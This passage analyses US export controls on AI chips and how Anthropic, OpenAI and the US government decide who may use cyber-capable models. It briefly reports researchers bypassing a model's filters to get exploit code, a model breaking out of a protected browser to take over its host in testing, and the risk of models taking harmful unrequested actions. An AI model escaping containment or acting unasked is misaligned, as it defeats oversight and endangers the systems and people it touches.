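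Seventeen of the 27 EU members were not on the favoured list. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government protested separately. They had a good case, because the rule divided a single market in which goods and services are supposed to move freely. A Polish developer could not simply have rented enough computing power in Germany to train a controlled model. To buy chips without a licence, a German data centre had to certify that it would not rent that much to a company from outside the favoured destinations without BIS's permission.

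On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. BIS went back to enforcing its older licence requirement, which covered exports to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Poland, Portugal, Malaysia and Singapore were free of the cap. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences when President Trump arrived in the Gulf that week.

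### The Gulf agreements

The United States and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, together with plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The press reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The licences that followed covered fewer chips than the reported understanding.

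| Date | Recipient | Quantity or terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | Equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which press reports applied to each company |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, two UAE companies and eight American ones | No licence needed |

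These figures are hard to add up because the chips differ in performance. The A100 is older and weaker than the H100, while the GB300 has more than twice the H100's processing performance. If the press reading is correct, G42's November 2025 authorisation was equivalent to over 70,000 H100s, more than the 2025 rule's default cap for the whole country. G42 could also have sought to exceed that cap under the 2025 rule, but it would have had to pass the validation process first.

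In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. The pledge covers the whole economy, so nobody can say how much of it was offered in exchange for access to chips. The Commerce Department attached what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements to the licences for G42 and Humain.

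In July 2026 the UAE obtained much better terms. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the country off its lists of destinations of concern for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which is generally reserved for close allies. For years the UAE had been a security partner that the regulations classed as a serious diversion risk, as Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) puts it. But its new group did not bring the usual freedom to buy chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and waived it only for recipients on an approved list:

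- UAE government agencies are on the list, but companies the government owns are not.
- Eight American companies are approved, along with their UAE subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply like anyone else, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

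Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS for approval. BIS says it will consider US security and foreign-policy interests and the applicant's compliance record, but *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (National Law Review, 2026), a law-firm article, calls the process undefined.

BIS justified the upgrade on strategic and technical grounds. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, including in the military campaign Operation Epic Fury, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that an American export control officer works there. The claim about trade controls may be true, but BIS published no assessment outsiders could check. The military and investment reasons have no bearing on whether a chip in Abu Dhabi will stay there, so the upgrade is at least partly a strategic exception.

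In the rule, BIS also says it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but BIS gives no reason in the rule for naming the company, and promising one applicant a favourable review is inconsistent with a uniform standard.

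Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain have met their security conditions, or how far the promised investments have progressed. US law keeps the information in export licence applications confidential, and the July rule gives neither the number of chips delivered to the UAE nor the results of any inspection. The July rule did not upgrade Saudi Arabia, and exporters still need licences to send advanced chips there.

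### The rule of November 2026

Dropping the 2025 rule left a gap in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and many of the new data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. Those sales appeared to be legal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any of them to China.

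The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule in a press release dated 15 November 2026 and put the rule on public display the next day. The rule was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must now assess applications under criteria that other parts of the government drafted.

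The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres in every country outside the United States. It works in this order:

1. Before shipping chips, the supplier finds out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them.
2. The supplier adds up the computing power that the data centre provides to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Access through a middleman counts, and linked data centres count as one.
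3. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
4. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary.
5. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the chips it already has.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. A Polish data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this provision, but it would need one to rent 800, even if they were split evenly between two linked sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold is less than half the quantity that the 2025 rule let a buyer receive as a low-volume order. The provision exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those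 that online shops use, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not said what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision at the deadline.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It will also review these applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting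 the secretary of state or the national security adviser. An earlier press account had also listed Norway and South Africa. Norway was a favoured destination in 2025, so companies had reason to wonder how officials chose the countries.

American companies and their subsidiaries do not need this country-based licence if the supplier reports its shipments every month. Microsoft, for example, could bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with the same locks and customers would have to apply. The exemption does not cover the worldwide provision, so an American operator that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies faces the same requirement as anyone else.

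The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country caps, provisions for validated data centres and control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survive: a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The UAE keeps its July terms, and BIS will presume approval for most applications from companies there that still need a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Approved UAE recipients must still comply with the data-centre provision.

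### Doubts about the November rule

The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS may lack the authority to impose every part of the new rule. BIS answers that when a data centre changes its customers, it makes a "transfer" of the chips within the country, which existing law covers. This stretches the meaning of "transfer", since the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner.

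BIS also reinterpreted its older rules. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this requirement always covered shipments to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Under the rule, companies that read the phrase more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). An operator that relied on BIS's own advice about cloud services has good reason to feel misled.

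Meanwhile, the standard for China itself has loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Chinese companies may therefore be able to import H200s under licence. The remote-access rule matters more for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could rent in Southeast Asia but not buy.

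### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration restricts some buyers but wants other countries to build on American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support a chosen package with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

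The order sets no security test for partner countries, so a country can qualify as a customer without showing that its export controls work. It places the legal duties on the exporting companies, which must follow US export controls and policies on end users. The countries' main role is to buy American products. The order directs US officials to help them create regulations, data policies and infrastructure that suit American AI, and to look for local rules that hinder American products. The programme does not replace export licences, so the chips in a package for a Malaysian company would still need approval.

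The case for this approach is that a country whose ministries and companies use American systems has less reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, and that American companies can see how their equipment is used. It is a reasonable commercial strategy, but it works as security policy only if licensing officials can refuse a sale that the rest of the government is promoting.

### Tiers, deals and end-use rules compared

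The tiers were the most predictable of these methods. A company in Portugal could work out its country's cap, read the security standard and decide whether validation was worth the cost. The caps also limited the damage from a mistake, because no country in the middle group could build up a very large stock of chips outside approved data centres. But the scheme lasted only four months, and nobody ever had to comply with it. A published standard helps applicants plan only if they expect it to survive a change of government, and protests from so many allies made its survival unlikely.

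Deals give the supplier more leverage over a particular buyer. Washington obtained investment and promises of tighter security from the UAE, and it has given G42 a deadline to restructure. Before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, similar pressure had led the company to agree to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. A few large sites, many of them run by American companies, may also be easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. The leverage continues after the first delivery, because buyers want each new generation of chips and BIS can shorten its approved list without advance notice.

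But the supplier can use this leverage to seek things that do not reduce leakage. For example, an investment in a Texas data centre does not make one in Abu Dhabi more secure. Other governments also learn from the Gulf agreements that money and military help count towards better access, but not how much of either they would need to get the same terms. If a deal goes wrong, it does so on a large scale, because the sites hold tens of thousands of chips.

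An end-use rule comes closest to a uniform standard because it depends on what a data centre does and applies equally in Warsaw and Abu Dhabi. It also addresses a form of leakage that customs checks and the Gulf deals could not stop by themselves. According to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived, so they evidently expected it to matter. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. That is possible if customers switch to Chinese chips, though Nvidia also had sales to lose.

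The rule depends heavily on what data centres know and disclose about their customers. A Chinese company could hide behind a middleman, or rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the threshold at every one. Splitting rentals this way is less useful for training one large model, because the chips must work closely together and sites that share the work count as linked. Running finished models is easier to spread across operators, so the threshold probably restrains training more.

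Licensing decisions are also hard to predict. The threshold is exact, but BIS has not published the factors it will weigh when a data centre above it applies. If BIS readily grants licences to operators in friendly countries but refuses other operators serving the same customers, the uniform rule will produce exceptions that outsiders cannot see. The separate licence for five countries and the exemption for American companies have already brought back some of the country-based treatment that the Trump administration objected to in 2025.

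## Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models: access decided by developers

US chip controls barely cover who may use a finished AI model over the internet. So when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it chose the users itself, giving the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American. A week later OpenAI expanded a programme in which security workers could apply for fewer restrictions on its models. By the autumn both companies let most defenders apply for access under published requirements and reserved the most dangerous functions for a smaller, closely vetted group.

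### Why the developers released the models in stages

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to require expertise that few people had. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. These are company claims, though maintainers had already patched the flaws that Anthropic gave as examples.

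Finding a software flaw helps both defenders, who can patch it, and attackers, who can exploit it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities, because writing exploits took experts a lot of time. A model that writes them within hours could remove that limit. If defenders get the model first, they can repair their software before attackers have anything similar. One patch protects everyone who installs it, so even a few months' head start is useful. A head start would help much less with a model that made biological weapons easier to build, because defenders have no equally quick repair for those.

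In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI said its new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic described the partners' systems as a very large part of what attackers can target worldwide. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were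 to share with one another what they learned, as far as they could.

In late April, an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand the group to 120 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* attributes the opposition to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the model for federal agencies. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say whether the White House had dropped its objection. The new group had more members from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors.

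Anthropic published some of its criteria for the June expansion. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and its code had to be important enough that a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This figure was not a threshold, since some partners qualified on another basis.

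Anthropic did not list the security requirements in its announcement or explain how it had estimated the number of people affected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that it also declined to name the new participants. An organisation that Anthropic turned down therefore could not compare itself with them. Hall's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* cites a Financial Times report that the new participants included Samsung and NATO. NATO might qualify because of the number of people its networks protect, or because it is a US-led military alliance.

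Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out commercial favours. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's computing that any sensible list would probably have included them, but some of the unnamed partners may have had a weaker case for inclusion.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that blocks high-risk cyber requests, and offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. By August Anthropic was widening access again through security products that run Mythos 5 in the background, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A hospital using one of these products might receive a list of suggested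 patches, but it could not ask the model for an exploit. This lets many more organisations benefit from the model without Anthropic having to trust each of them with direct access.

### Anthropic's published tiers

On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for its Mythos models under an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only its less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each with its own tests.

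| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work, secure login | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Background checks, controlled devices, proof of testing experience | Two weeks |
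| Specialized Access | Break-in tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | None |

The requirements are specific enough for applicants to plan how to meet them. For instance, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supplies a client reference or test report from the past year. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

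Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the highest tier. New applicants face an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic does not say whether existing members must pass the same review. If they do not, they have a strategic exception to the published standard. Under that standard, a software company that mainly scans its own code would seem to belong in Defense Access.

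### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. On 14 April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A week earlier, Anthropic had made roughly that kind of central decision about access to Claude Mythos.

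Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's thousands of users with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos. The gap between the companies was smaller than it looks from these numbers, because most of OpenAI's users were to get its ordinary models with fewer refusals. The new GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, went first to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

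In May OpenAI put its security tools under the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called more open than Mythos "but still carefully gated". In August it divided trusted access into two levels, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes:

- Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cyber requests to general models. It is for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches.
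- Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, which can also develop exploits and test whether they work.

OpenAI compared the access levels on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. The test is OpenAI's own, but the gap is so large that Red is clearly the level that matters for offensive work. Blue mainly prevents defenders' routine work from being blocked by mistake.

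Applicants for either level must prove who they are. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor resembles Anthropic's test of importance and is just as hard for an applicant to measure. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, although some had Red access "as an exception". OpenAI does not explain how they got it.

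### The limits on Astra

On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the company's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a goal. In tests with security experts, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and took control of the computer running it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

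OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra generally with strong filters, and to limit advanced cyber work at first to what Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called a small group of testers. Access through Daybreak Blue was to follow, but by 30 November it had done so only in part. Blue users could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation that also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red access itself. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required another approval in addition to Red. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore still had Astra's standard filters three months after the announcement.

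Vetting users addresses only one of the two risks OpenAI named. The other was that the model might take harmful actions nobody asked for, which could happen to an honest, well-run customer too. OpenAI relies on training and automatic monitoring to address this second risk.

### Invitation and verification

A developer that grants access by invitation can do so within days, start with the companies whose patches protect the most people, and monitor a small group more easily than a large one. But organisations that cannot see how to qualify will lobby instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that such organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours those with contacts at the company, regardless of their importance to security.

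Verification gives unknown applicants a fairer chance because it does not depend on whom they know. However, a passport provides little evidence of what its holder intends to do. Each new user also adds an account that could be stolen, so since September OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for proof of past work, which is better evidence of purpose than identity alone but favours established firms over talented newcomers.

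The two methods suit different levels of danger. OpenAI opened its programme widely when its cyber model was, according to The Next Web, less capable than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Once OpenAI had a model it rated Critical, it also started with a small group. Anthropic took applications for Mythos after spending six months building safeguards. For a new and dangerous model, it is reasonable to invite users for a short period and then admit them by published criteria, provided the first group does not keep its advantage permanently.

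### What defenders found and repaired

Most of the available figures come from the developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initial update published on 22 May, said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

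Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. Far fewer flaws reached the end of the process than entered it.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
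| Patched | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws went to maintainers unchecked, because those maintainers had asked to receive them directly. About 14% of the reported flaws had patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used Anthropic's figures for all severities to calculate a rate of 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed findings. Anthropic had anticipated such criticism, noting that maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw and that it had probably missed some patches. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Several maintainers had told it that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

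In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the best-known flaws Mythos had found, though he already knew which bug to look for. There is better evidence that Mythos is skilled at complete attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute judged it a step up from other models, and Anthropic says Mythos was the first model to finish both of the institute's simulated attacks.

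The shortage of people to make repairs weakens the case that access to the strongest model is the main need. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These customers were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it gives out Claude usage credits, which do not directly pay for maintainers' time. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative aims to help maintainers fix the vulnerabilities that are found, and more than 30 projects had joined when ITPro reported on it.

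Partners with early access at first faced limits on sharing what they found. Anthropic loosened the limits in May, amid pressure from lawmakers and others who feared that smaller organisations would lose out, according to Quartz (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent risk.

Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and The Next Web reports that members of a private online forum broke in on launch day. Neither account describes any resulting damage. Limiting access to 50 organisations still leaves far more than 50 points of entry, because each developer and customer also has contractors.

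These numbers are mostly counts of flaws and provide little information about attacks that defenders prevented. The main exception is a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which Anthropic says a partner bank stopped with the model's help.

### Is systemic importance a merit criterion?

When the purpose of access is to prevent harm, developers can legitimately choose organisations because many people depend on them, even though this looks like favouritism towards the powerful. In the earlier worked example, an applicant's importance would raise the benefit of admitting it, while security requirements would lower the chance of a leak. Anthropic would be making a strategic exception if it excused an important applicant from those requirements, but there is no public evidence that it has.

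A large bank meets the criterion most easily, because millions of people rely on its payments and it can afford strong security and staff to repair the flaws the model finds. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic rejected another bank of the same size with equal security. If it did, the criterion would not explain why only one of them got access.

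Two volunteers might maintain an open-source library that most web servers use, so that one flaw exposes hundreds of millions of people. If importance means the number of people who depend on the code, the project should rank near the bank despite its tiny budget. Anthropic partly recognised this by scanning such projects itself and giving money and credits to open-source foundations. Since October, a maintainer can also apply for Defense Access as an individual, with a paid account and a photo ID. Help with writing and testing patches may be more useful to that maintainer than a higher tier.

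The hospital system is the hardest case. Suppose it treats 4 million people in a country with no Glasswing partners. It would fall far short of 100 million people even if it served the whole population. It would still get some protection when foreign suppliers patched the software it bought. But Just Security points out that hospitals and other poorly funded organisations often run old systems for which no patches exist.

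The number of people at risk also doesn't show how much access would help them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would affect 100 million people at the bank and 4 million at the hospital system. If the model cuts the bank's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 0.8%, the expected number of people affected each year falls by 200,000. If it cuts the hospital system's chance from 10% to 4%, the number falls by 240,000. The comparison would reverse if the hospital system lacked staff to act on the model's findings. A fair criterion would therefore consider how exposed an applicant is and whether it can make repairs, as well as how many people it serves.

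Anthropic's figure of 100 million particularly disadvantages small countries. Their national systems count as less important because fewer people live there, although losing its only hospital network could be as serious for a small country as a much larger failure would be for the United States. The August products and October tiers reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic lists no nationality requirement for Defense Access and opens the tier to operators of critical infrastructure, so the hospital could now apply.

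### Private companies and other countries' security

Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, decided who could use Mythos early, and therefore which countries' computer systems became safer first. Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined and asked why a private American firm was making decisions that affected their national security. The EU's cybersecurity agency was not in the first group given access. Companies answer mainly to their owners, unlike governments that restrict exports, which answer to voters and can negotiate with their allies. Axios noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their models' dangerous capabilities while keeping those capabilities from attackers.

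The choice also affects competition. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists all three among the companies that may build OpenAI's cyber models into their products. According to Just Security, organisations without access may move to services run by a few trusted companies that have it. This might improve their security, but they would depend on fewer suppliers, many of them American.

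The best reply is that no public body had a process ready in April. The US government was divided. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The White House opposed wider civilian access but was preparing to help other federal agencies use the model. Waiting for these bodies to agree, and then for allied governments to join them, could have used up much of the head start. Anthropic also said at the launch that an independent body of public and private organisations might be best placed to do such work in the medium term.

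This justifies Anthropic's decision to choose the first users itself, but not its decision to keep the basis of the choice private. The company could have published its security requirements in April without anyone's permission, or asked allied cybersecurity agencies to nominate the systems whose failure would hurt their countries most. Detailed criteria for Mythos models appeared only in October. Since then the US government has helped review applicants for the highest tier, which involves a public authority but gives the allies no more say than before.

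## The US government's list of trusted partners

In June 2026 the US government began intervening in decisions about model access that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making themselves. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to choose the early users of their most powerful models together with federal officials. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. It readmitted some American organisations two weeks after that and lifted the ban at the end of the month. The White House finished its rules for later models in August but did not publish them, so companies that wanted to become trusted partners had no public criteria to work towards.

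### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret US networks, uses the results to decide which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it a significant choice to let an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

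The other was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days for a model. If the government receives it on 1 March and keeps it for the full 30 days, the partners get it on 31 March, and four weeks of partner access would delay general release until 28 April. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

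The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a developer can decline to take part. Because the order also gives nobody a right enforceable in court against the government, a company left off the partner list cannot use it to challenge its exclusion.

The order gives early access two purposes, promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria for choosing among the many organisations that could serve those purposes. An earlier section lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help, including access to covered models where appropriate. If officials follow that section, they will admit organisations far too small to meet Anthropic's benchmark of 100 million people at risk.

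### From the ban to its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, in the United States or abroad. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

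The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own older models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted the ban lifted. But the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, sided with the government and accused Anthropic of recklessly releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models*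 (2026).

| Date | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public for Fable 5, Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners | Selected US organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | A small group whose names the government knew |
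| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | The public for Fable 5 from 1 July |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI may launch GPT-5.6 broadly | The public, once OpenAI launches it |

The letter of 26 June also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

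By the time Commerce lifted the ban on Anthropic's models, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It had also offered the government several things, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued older cooperation, and Anthropic did not describe it as a condition for getting its models back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment with US interests is a much looser standard than whether a filter blocks a known technique.

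### Why access inside the United States can count as an export

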